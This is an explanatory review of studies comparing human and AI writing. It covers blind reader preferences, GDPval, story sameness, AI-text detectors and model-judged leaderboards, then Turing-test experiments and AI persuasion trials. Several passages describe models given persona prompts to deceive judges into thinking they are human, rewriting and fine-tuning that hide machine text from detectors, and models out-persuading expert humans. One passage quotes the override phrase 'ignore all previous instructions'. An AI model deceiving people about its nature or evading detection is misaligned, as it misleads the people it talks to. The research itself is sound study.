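General readers in that study agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For the quality of the prompted excerpts, it was 0.08 among general readers and 0.41 among trained writers. The 57% preference for the machine was therefore a small majority among readers whose tastes varied widely.

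Asano and Bastos gave 58 readers, most of them with a background in Japanese literature or creative writing, the first halves of 25 human-written stories, each with four possible endings. The readers ranked the endings, which earned 10, 7, 4 or 1 points, from first place to last. If readers ranked at random, each type of ending would average 137.5 points over the 25 stories.

| Ending | Average total |
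| --- | --- |
| Author and GPT-4 together | 145.0 |
| Author's original | 139.6 |
| GPT-4 with detailed instructions | 134.6 |
| GPT-4 with only the first half of the story | 130.7 |

Only the top and bottom rows differed by clearly more than noise. The spread of scores varied more than the averages did. The authors' original endings got both the most enthusiastic and the harshest responses, while the collaborative endings got few of either. In later discussions, readers called the collaborative endings polished and free of obvious faults, but not very original.

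This matters because people don't choose books by average score. Suppose ten readers rate two stories. Five give the human story 9 out of 10 and five give it 3, while all ten give the machine's story 6.5. The machine's story has the higher average, 6.5 to 6, but only the human story has readers who would recommend it to a friend.

### Many readers, few texts

A study with only a few texts can provide little evidence about human and machine writing in general, even if it has thousands of readers. In the first experiment in *Bot or not*, 1,682 people each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. On average, they rated ChatGPT's stories as better and more absorbing. But if one of the three human stories were unusually weak and scored 3 instead of 6, the human average would fall by one point, however many people read it.

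In Farrell's study, library visitors in the small Italian town of Mortara rated two stories by GPT-4o and one by Alberto Moravia, published in 1954. GPT-4o's stories averaged 7.33 and 7.42 out of 10, and Moravia's averaged 6.83. Only 18 people rated all three, and their scores for each story varied by about two points, so chance could easily explain the gap. Even a reliable difference would have shown only that these readers liked Moravia's story less, perhaps because they found a 70-year-old story slow.

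The best-known comparison is a quiz that *The New York Times* published in March 2026. More than 86,000 readers took part, and 54% preferred the machine's text, as Chakrabarty and colleagues note. With that many readers, the random sampling error is only a fraction of a percentage point. But the readers chose to take part, so they don't represent the public, and the quiz used only five pairs of passages, so changing one pair could have moved the result by several points.

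The choice of passages makes the result even harder to interpret. The *Times* had a model pick an existing piece of strong writing and then write its own version, so the model selected the human writing used in the comparison. In the blog post *AI or Humans?*, mleddy (2026) objects that some of the human samples aren't especially good, and that any reader of modern American poetry would probably recognize one of them. FlowingData (2026) points out that short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence, and expects longer ones to favor human writers for now.

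Experiments with other stories had the opposite result. Researchers writing in *Down To Earth* had ChatGPT generate three stories. In three experiments, more than 2,000 people read stories by ChatGPT and by human writers, and they generally found the human stories more absorbing, however the stories were labelled. These experiments have the same weakness as *Bot or not* because they used only three stories from ChatGPT.

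### What happens when readers know

Readers tend to like a text less when they believe a machine wrote it. In *Bot or not*, researchers deliberately mislabelled the authorship of some stories, and people rated stories higher when they thought a person had written them, regardless of who actually had. PsyPost describes five experiments in which this bias persisted when researchers varied the genre, the point of view, and whether the characters were people, animals or robots. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that researchers found the bias difficult to reduce. Language models show it too, and more strongly than people, according to *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025). Anyone who uses a model to grade writing should therefore hide the author's identity from it as well.

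Authorship labels seem to affect readers' ratings of a story more than their willingness to spend time and money on it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, showed 654 people part of a story that GPT-4 had written, and told some of them that a person was the author. Readers rated the story lower when they thought a machine had written it, but most were willing to spend as much time and money to finish it (Johnson, 2025). Blind preferences might therefore predict sales better than the label studies suggest, although offering to finish one story in an experiment is very different from choosing a novel in a bookshop.

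### Professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the largest effort to apply blind comparison to documents that people write for a living. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and each takes an expert about seven hours on average. The tasks call for legal and business documents, spreadsheets and slides, so the benchmark covers much more than prose.

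On a subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a person's without being told which was which. Comparisons took more than an hour on average, so they were far more careful than a reader's choice in an online quiz. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the expert judged the model's work to be as good as or better than the person's.

| Model | Released | Wins and ties against professionals |
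| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.8% |

The figure for GPT-4o comes from BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range of jobs*, and the one for GPT-5 comes from CoinGeek. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, again with expert judges.

Because ties count in the model's favor, a model can score 50% while losing more often than it wins. If experts call a fifth of the comparisons ties, for example, a model that scores 50% has won 30% and lost 50%. At 70.9%, the model loses 29.1% of the comparisons, so it wins more often than it loses unless more than about two-fifths are ties.

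Some of the early losses had little to do with the models' professional knowledge. Claude Opus 4.1 was particularly good at layout and appearance, and lost most often because it failed to follow instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and black squares spoiled more than half of the PDFs it produced. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the squares with a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files as images. The prompt also contained other advice, and as a whole it raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points. Part of the later improvement may therefore come from models checking how their documents look, which is useful to clients but isn't the same as better analysis.

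The experts could sometimes guess which model they were judging. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. These clues may have lowered the models' scores, given the bias against machine authors. The experts also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so there was often no clear winner.

Each comparison takes an hour of expert time, which is expensive, so researchers have begun to use models as judges. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one that agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but they still recommend human graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge GDPval tasks. Three models tested as judges agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time. That is slightly higher than the agreement among human experts,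 but models could share wrong preferences.

OpenAI published no GDPval results in *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ran an adapted version of GDPval, on which Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the standard formula, 1 / (1 + 10^(45/400)), Astra's work would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol's. Astra took an average of 24 steps per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it did less work. Every's staff similarly found that Astra stopped too soon on their projects.

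### Whether the results form a trend

Ordinary readers' accuracy can't show whether models have become better writers, because it was already close to 50% in 2020. Readers were right 52% of the time both with GPT-3's news articles and in one of the *Bot or not* experiments, which would suggest almost no progress if accuracy were the measure.

Readers' preferences could show whether models are improving, but each study used different texts, readers and instructions, so the results can't be combined into a trend like METR's time horizons. Max Read, a writer on technology and culture, argues in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that people consistently prefer the machine's output by a modest margin. That fits the quizzes and *Bot or not*, but not the three experiments described in Down To Earth or the trained writers' judgments of prompted models. One study found a large reversal in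 preferences after fine-tuning, but this came from extra training on an author's books, so it doesn't measure improvement between generations of models.

GDPval comes closest to showing a real trend, since experts judged successive models on the same kinds of task. The score rose about 25 points in the 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5, then another 32 points in the four months to GPT-5.2. This is strong evidence of progress on well-specified professional documents, although OpenAI created the benchmark and reported the scores for its own models.

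No comparable series exists for fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues, Farrell, and Asano and Bastos all used models from 2023 or 2024. By then, models could already write passages of a few hundred words that many readers liked as much as a skilled person's. These studies don't show how well the models of late 2026 write, or whether any model can hold a reader's interest for 300 pages. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that the models of the time could not sustain a long narrative without human help.

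Sales are rough evidence of how readers judge whole books. Chakrabarty later studied more than 14,000 self-published titles and found that those with signs of AI generation sold fewer copies than human-written ones, according to Holloway in *News Summary*. Readers may have found the books worse, but people who publish machine-written books may also spend less time on editing, covers and marketing.

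## Large-scale analysis of machine-written text

Readers in a blind comparison usually see only one or two texts from each author, so they can't notice that a language model often produces variations on a single answer when given the same request many times. Researchers who compare thousands of texts can measure this sameness and train software to recognize machine writing that fools most readers.

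In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the beginning of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. GPT-4 wrote 100 other endings. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, in 18 he says the second right, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark. A person could have written any one of these endings, and a reader who saw just one might admire the bakery as a realistic detail. But nobody would believe that 100 people had written them all independently.

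### Comparing 60,000 stories

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, looked for such patterns in current models' fiction. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn each of 10,272 published short stories by human authors into a writing prompt that kept the story's main characters, setting and thematic direction. Five models then wrote a story from each prompt, producing more than 51,000 stories. The stories in the full collection average about 4,750 words, roughly ten times the length of the excerpts in most blind comparisons.

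The researchers wanted to compare how the stories were told, separately from their wording. GPT-5.1 first converted 600 of the stories into outlines that recorded features such as the characters' motives, the chain of events and the order of scenes. It then compared the six versions of each story and proposed questions with fixed answers, such as whether the narrator comments on the theme. After merging near-duplicates, the researchers had 304 questions, which Gemini 3 Flash answered for every story. Two people checked 240 of the answers, and on average they agreed with Gemini slightly more than with each other.

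The table shows some of the largest differences.

| Feature of the story | Human authors | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shows emotion mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Has no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Presents the protagonist's choices as morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| Refers to another work by name | 47% | 24% |
| Names emotions directly | 29% | 8% |

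None of these features is strong evidence by itself. If half of a set of stories are machine-written, and a story picked at random has a narrator who comments on the theme, the chance that a model wrote it rises only from 50% to about 60%. But suppose a single source, equally likely to be human or a model, supplies 100 stories and 77 have such a narrator. If the stories are independent, the odds are about 600,000 to 1 that the source is a model.

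Many weak clues can also add up within one long story. Russell and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on 257 of the features, excluding those related to style. On new stories, it told human from machine with a macro-F1 of 93.2%, a score that gives the two groups equal weight even though there are five times as many machine stories. A program that labelled every story machine-written would be right 83% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 45%.

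A program trained directly on the text of the stories scored 99.9%, so plot is not the best way to detect machine fiction, but it is harder to disguise. When Gemini rewrote 278 of its own stories to remove clichés and overwrought passages, the plot-based classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

The classifier was also right 68% of the time when identifying which of the six sources wrote a story, compared with 17% for guessing. Claude's stories escalate the least and tend to avoid dream sequences. GPT's often use gossip to move the plot, Gemini's have tidy endings and bleak settings, and DeepSeek's reveal important background early. Kimi's have few distinguishing traits. These profiles may be less reliable than the overall difference between people and models. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* quotes a version of the study's abstract that lists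 dream sequences as GPT's habit, while the current version lists gossip.

The 404 Media headline also goes further than the evidence, because the researchers measured how machine stories differ from human ones and didn't ask anyone which were better. The study's design may have increased some of the differences. The models received a summary of someone else's idea that included its theme, which may have made them more likely to state it. The human stories were also good enough for an editor to publish, while the models' stories were unselected first attempts.

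### How similar are the stories to each other?

Russell and colleagues treated each story's answers as coordinates in a space with many dimensions. The five models' stories form overlapping groups, and the human stories lie in a separate region. Human stories are also more spread out, lying about a fifth farther from their average than machine stories do from theirs.

Another measure defined a story as rare if it was far from its 25 nearest neighbors. By this measure, 25% of the human stories were among the rarest tenth of all stories, compared with 7% of the machine stories. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because the collection contained five machine stories for every human one, which gave machine stories more potential neighbors. Still, the rarest 1% of the test stories included 42 by people and 41 by models.

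For *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) collected short stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to 44 prompts, and had ten models write stories from the same prompts. Judges then saw one story and decided which of two others was more similar to it. When the first story was by a model and the other two were by a different model and a person, human judges chose the second model's story 91% of the time. Larger automated comparisons had similar results.

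The study also suggests why a single machine story can pass for human. Judges given a human story usually thought a machine story was more similar to it than another person's story was, though this comparison involved only 11 sets of stories. That would happen if models write stories near the middle of the human range. Suppose four human stories are at 10, 30, 70 and 90 on some scale, and every machine story is at about 50. The human story at 30 is about 20 points from any machine story but an average of 40 from the other human stories. Each machine story would therefore look typical even though the machine stories as a set had almost none of the variety of the human ones.

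It is less clear how strong the sameness is outside fiction. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected metaphors about time from many models and found near-identical sentences about rivers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. But neither team asked people for metaphors, and many people would presumably say "river" too. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas still counted as highly similar on the original study's scale, because they answered the same prompt. Pairs in the original data counted as highly similar two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after allowing for this.

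Variety also depends on the prompt. Thennal and Hatzel found that telling models what to avoid, or making their choice of words more random, did little to vary the plots. But *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports that adding an author's biography to the prompt made the texts substantially more varied, so that they differed more within a genre than human texts did. Models can therefore produce a wide range of writing if someone supplies the variety, but many people typing the same plain request will probably get less varied texts.

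### How detectors work

The oldest kind of detector uses the same calculation as pretraining. It runs a text through a language model and averages the log-probabilities of the tokens. If the average is unusually high, meaning the words were easy to predict, the detector labels the text as machine-written. It can mislabel human writing because people also write predictable sentences, especially in formal documents.

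Newer detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes how the company Pangram trains its detector on human texts paired with closely matching machine texts. The pairing stops the detector from learning shortcuts such as "texts about gardening are human". Pangram also looks for human texts that its detector wrongly flags and adds more like them to the training data.

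Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in versions available in June 2026. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each, all written before ChatGPT existed. Three models generated the machine texts, given either a short, plain prompt or five passages by an author whose style they were to imitate.

| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Plain machine text missed | Imitations missed |
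| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |

Accuracy varies with the detector and the text. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, reports that open-source detectors labelled up to 78% of human text as machine-written. Commercial detectors did much better, but they too became less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth.

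A low false-alarm rate is especially important when most of the texts are human. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 abstracts and models rewrote 1,000 of them. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly flag about two of the 9,000 human abstracts, while a detector with a 4% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 360.

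General-purpose models can now detect machine-written text too. In May 2026, people mocked *Granta* magazine for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier models need only one text* that this approach was only a few months premature. With a simple prompt, Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. One of the researchers works at Pangram, but bias in the company's favor is unlikely to explain a result in which a cheaper rival matches its product.

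Models can also explain their verdicts, but the explanations aren't always reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before language models existed as proof that a text was human. Its accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose fell from 80% to 35% when it used this argument on texts that a model had rewritten from human ideas.

### What editing and imitation do to detection

Detectors err mostly by missing machine text. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on one author's books can hide nearly all of its output from Pangram. Prompting a model to imitate an author is easier but works less well. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 25% of the scientific imitations but only 1% of the fictional ones, perhaps because scientific papers leave less room for an author's own style.

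Detectors often miss text that a language model has rewritten. In *Large Language Model Turnover*, the detector Pangram missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of machine-rewritten abstracts, depending on the field. The rate also varied strongly with the version of the model that rewrote them, so a detector's makers have to keep retraining it. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), detectors missed more than 96% of rewritten abstracts that had been altered again to make them look human.

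Lightly edited text poses a different problem because the correct label isn't obvious. If a researcher writes an abstract and a model corrects 2% of the words, calling the result machine-written would mislead most people. Pangram has separate labels for such texts, but they are less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that Pangram had a much higher false-alarm rate on essays when the researchers counted a "mixed" verdict as AI use. GPTZero's rate rose only slightly with this change, but about tenfold when they also accepted its less confident verdicts.

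A detector's "human" result is much weaker evidence than its "AI" result, because it may mean either that a person wrote the text or that someone made a modest effort to disguise machine-written text.

### Leaderboards graded by models

Some writing leaderboards use a language model as the judge instead of human readers. Each competing model responds to the same writing prompts. The judge then scores every text against a list of criteria or picks the better of two, and software turns the results into a ranking. Using a model as the judge makes thousands of comparisons affordable.

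Model judges have known biases toward longer texts, the text shown first, and writing by themselves or closely related models. The effect of order is fairly easy to remove by running every comparison in both orders. If a judge picks the first of two equally good stories 60% of the time, each story will then win half the comparisons on average.

Favoritism toward related models is harder to prevent, because removing the names may not hide which company's model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could name the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A comparison isn't really blind if the judge can recognize a related model's writing, though the judge may not favor it.

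Model judges do better on narrower questions. GPT-5 agreed with people 81% of the time about which of two stories was more similar to a third story, while people agreed with each other 86% of the time. Thennal and Hatzel chose this question partly because direct ratings of creativity are inconsistent and biased.

A judge that reads one or two texts at a time also can't penalize a model for repeating itself across many texts. A model could put the same bakery in every story about a lost traveler and still get a high score for each one.

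### Why writing has no trend line like the one for code

METR can compare programming models from different years because a program checks whether each attempt succeeded and the time humans need for each task provides a common scale. Writing has no such check or scale, so a new judge may prefer different things from the old one, and a higher rank shows only that a model beat its current competitors. Text length can't replace working time as a scale, because a good poem may take longer to write than a bad novel chapter.

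Different companies' models have come to give more similar answers to open-ended prompts. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the same prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between answers from different companies' models. When prompts asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For a broader set of requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

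Models' answers may therefore be growing more alike, but similarity is a poor measure of quality. Two excellent answers can be similar, and newer models may also share a length or layout that makes their answers look closer in meaning than they are. Patel and colleagues write that no framework existed for tracking the originality or diversity of models' creative output over time.

Progress in recognizing machine writing is much easier to measure than progress in writing good stories, because researchers know who wrote each text and can check a model's answers. Desai and colleagues asked models who had supplied the ideas and who had written the prose in each of 860 documents. GPT-4o got both right for 27% of them, GPT-5.2 for 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2 for 91%.

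### How much published text is machine-written?

Researchers can estimate the share of machine-written text in a collection without deciding who wrote any particular document. They need a marker that is more common in machine text, such as a word that models overuse. If the marker appears in a fraction h of human texts, a fraction m of machine texts and a fraction f of the whole collection, the machine-written share is

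share = (f − h) / (m − h)

Suppose a word appears in 2% of human abstracts and 22% of machine-edited ones, and 6% of this year's abstracts contain it. The estimated share of machine-edited abstracts is (6 − 2) / (22 − 2), or 20%, although this method can't identify which ones they are. Researchers usually get the human rate from texts published before ChatGPT, so the estimate will be too high if people have since started using the word more themselves. Combining many words makes the estimate less sensitive to changes in the popularity of any one.

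A detector's flag can also serve as the marker. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 14.9% of research abstracts from 2023–2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Neither flagged any from 2013–2015, so h is about zero. When the researchers had a model lightly edit the older abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. If all AI use in the recent abstracts was similar light editing, the formula gives a share of about 23% for both detectors.

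That agreement is encouraging, but the estimated share depends heavily on how people used the models. Pangram detected about 97% of abstracts that a model had written from the article itself. If all AI use were like that, the share would be only about 15%, but it could be far above 23% if many authors had disguised their use.

Estimates for books are rougher. Russell and colleagues cite a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon, of which Pangram flagged nearly 20% as largely machine-written. That share had risen 41% in a year. It is a share of titles and isn't weighted by sales, so a novel with no buyers counts as much as a bestseller.

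The growing share of text written by machines shows that people find models convenient, but people may accept worse writing to save money or time. In Chakrabarty's later study, self-published books with signs of AI generation sold fewer copies. AI-written admissions essays are common even though they are penalized. The share could also double without any improvement in the models if more people started using them.

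## Turing tests and persuasion trials

In recent experiments, people who chatted for up to 15 minutes failed to pick out language models that had instructions on how to seem human. They failed even though a conversation should make a machine easier to catch than a finished story would, since a judge can ask follow-up questions, change the subject or type nonsense to see what happens. Other researchers have found that models are better than skilled people at changing people's opinions and persuading them to give money.

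### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed judging machines by conversation. He started with the question "Can machines think?" and argued that settling it by how people normally use the words would amount to an opinion poll. He thought that absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

In the game's first form, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) treats that error rate as the pass mark, so a machine has to deceive people only as often as the man does.

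People often quote a different standard, under which a machine passes if at least 30% of judges misidentify it after five minutes. The figure comes from Turing's prediction of how well machines would do around the year 2000, and *Who are you?* (2026) notes that it wasn't part of his criterion. In 2014, the organisers of a contest at the University of Reading applied this standard when they announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed.

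### A person and a machine side by side

Most modern versions drop the man and the woman and ask judges to tell a person from a machine. In the simplest ones, each judge talks to a single partner. *Who are you?* describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used the harder three-party version, in which the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and can compare them directly. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer experiment.

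The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants took turns as the judge and as the human partner. The judge had up to five minutes to chat with a human and a machine on a split screen, then chose the one they thought was human. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and the software delayed the machine's replies so they didn't arrive suspiciously fast. The 1,023 games had about eight messages per conversation.

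Some models received only a minimal prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human, and gave background such as recent news. Others also received a persona prompt, which instructed them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

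| System | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges were trying. Judges who guessed at random would have picked it as the human half the time.

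GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73% with a persona prompt and 36% without one. GPT-4o, which had no persona, won 21% of the time, so the gap between 73% and 21% is mostly due to the instructions. In an earlier test with one partner per judge, GPT-4o did have a persona, and judges took it for a person 77% of the time.

Jones and Bergen argue that a model still counts as passing if researchers had to tell it how to behave, since every AI system needs instructions of some kind and developers could build the same behaviour into a model by fine-tuning. That seems right, because the prompt doesn't write the replies, and the model still has to handle whatever the judge types. But the models had been told that they were in a Turing test and didn't work out for themselves how to win it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human-like but may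 be worse at figuring out how to do so.

### What the judges asked

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk in 61%, asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%, and asked whether their partner was human in 19%.

Judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to override a model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Models are trained on many descriptions of experiences such as falling in love, so they can easily write new ones.

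When judges explained their choices, they most often mentioned writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%). Their verdicts tended to be more accurate when they noticed how a partner handled questions, or judged someone human because they didn't know something. A model with wide general knowledge therefore has to avoid showing much of it in order to pass as human.

### When the machine wins more than half the time

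A win rate of 73% means that judges noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and people but misread it, as many readers in *Bot or not* probably did. Reversing every judge's verdict would have correctly identified the real person in 73% of games.

A mistaken rule can produce this result even if only some judges follow it. Suppose half of them guess at random and the other half always choose the partner who uses slang. A model that uses slang will then win 75% of its games against people who don't.

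Judges have to compare each partner with their own idea of how people chat, and the persona prompt was written to fit that idea. The human participants had no such instructions, and a 45-year-old who types full sentences may not match what judges expect. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it didn't match their idea of AI. One said, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

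Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tested directly whether judges were missing real differences between human and machine answers. They collected written answers from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5 to questions about short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstandings. More than 3,800 people then saw pairs of answers, one human and one machine, and tried to tell which was which.

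A simple statistical model could tell the human and machine answers apart using features such as length, typos and punctuation. It was right 98% of the time with GPT-4's answers and 92.5% with GPT-5's. People did much worse with GPT-5's answers. They were right about two-thirds of the time when asked to find the machine's answer, and only 55% to 58% when asked to find the human's (both figures are converted from the study's sensitivity scores). GPT-5 was a far better judge than people were, so a failure to tell the answers apart can result more from the judge's limits than from the text. As a judge, GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer whether the researchers asked for the machine's or the human's, so it was right more often than chance on the first question and less often than chance on the second.

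### A stricter version of the game

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result from Jones and Bergen. They followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could, with no time limit, and ran 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo and 37 with a man imitating a woman. They excluded computer science and philosophy students from the GPT-4-Turbo games because Turing had said that the interrogator shouldn't be an expert on machines. GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed. Judges identified the computer in 36 of its 37 games (97%), but identified the man in only 16 of the other 37 (43%).

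The researchers attribute other studies' more favourable results to five-minute limits, noting that only four of their own 74 games ended that quickly. But game length didn't predict whether their judges were right. That doesn't rule out an effect of time limits, since judges decided when to stop and probably stopped early when they felt sure.

Jones and Bergen's longer experiment is better evidence on this point. They recruited 205 more people through Prolific and made every game last 15 minutes, which nearly tripled the number of messages. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Judges picked GPT-5 over the person 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Time pressure therefore doesn't explain why models passed in the original experiment, although GPT-5's narrower win compared with GPT-4.5's might mean extra time helps judges a little.

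GPT-4-Turbo more likely failed because of its prompt. Temtsin and colleagues told it to answer formally, in up to two sentences, but also to make frequent grammatical errors. Few people write like that in a chat. GPT-4-Turbo was also an older model, and GPT-4o without a persona lost 79% of its five-minute games. The Canterbury experiment is good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo failed with this prompt, but weak evidence about how newer models would do with better prompts.

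Its man-and-woman games are still useful because they provide the benchmark Turing asked for. Judges in those games were wrong 57% of the time. If that rate carried over to Jones and Bergen's participants, GPT-4.5 would pass easily at 73% and GPT-5 would just pass at 59%.

### Longer games in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to fail in Finland because models have been trained on far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In May 2026, 36 people took part in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine. Of the judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

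This time, the researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to write a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator, rather than writing a persona themselves. The prompt recommended short answers, incomplete sentences, occasional forgetfulness and light sarcasm, and warned against lists and constant friendly validation. So a newer model could at least describe how to seem human when asked, which Bergen had doubted the earlier models could do.

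Judges often went wrong by trusting colloquial Finnish. They cited it as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges, and were right in two and wrong in 15; the other six were undecided. Judges who tested known weaknesses of language models did better. Segersven and Henttonen also describe earlier games among rock climbers, in which a model used climbing slang fluently but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

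The Finnish experiment is a less demanding test than its length suggests. Judges asked a median of five questions, fewer than they could have asked in one of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, and the software matched the length of the model's answers to the human's. With 33 definite verdicts, the data are also compatible with judges being right almost two-thirds of the time.

None of these experiments selected judges for their skill at spotting machines. Jones and Bergen found that knowledge of language models and frequent chatbot use made no consistent difference to judges' accuracy. But in Russell and colleagues' study, the majority vote of five frequent users misjudged only one of 300 articles, so practised judges might do better than the people in these games, especially if they pooled their verdicts.

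### Changing minds

A model can influence someone without passing for a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers were mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

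In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference between a group's average final rating and the control group's, after adjusting for initial views. If both groups start at an average of 50, and the persuasion group ends at 62 and the control group at 51, the effect is 11 points.

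| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary online participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After they lost, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points in that experiment.

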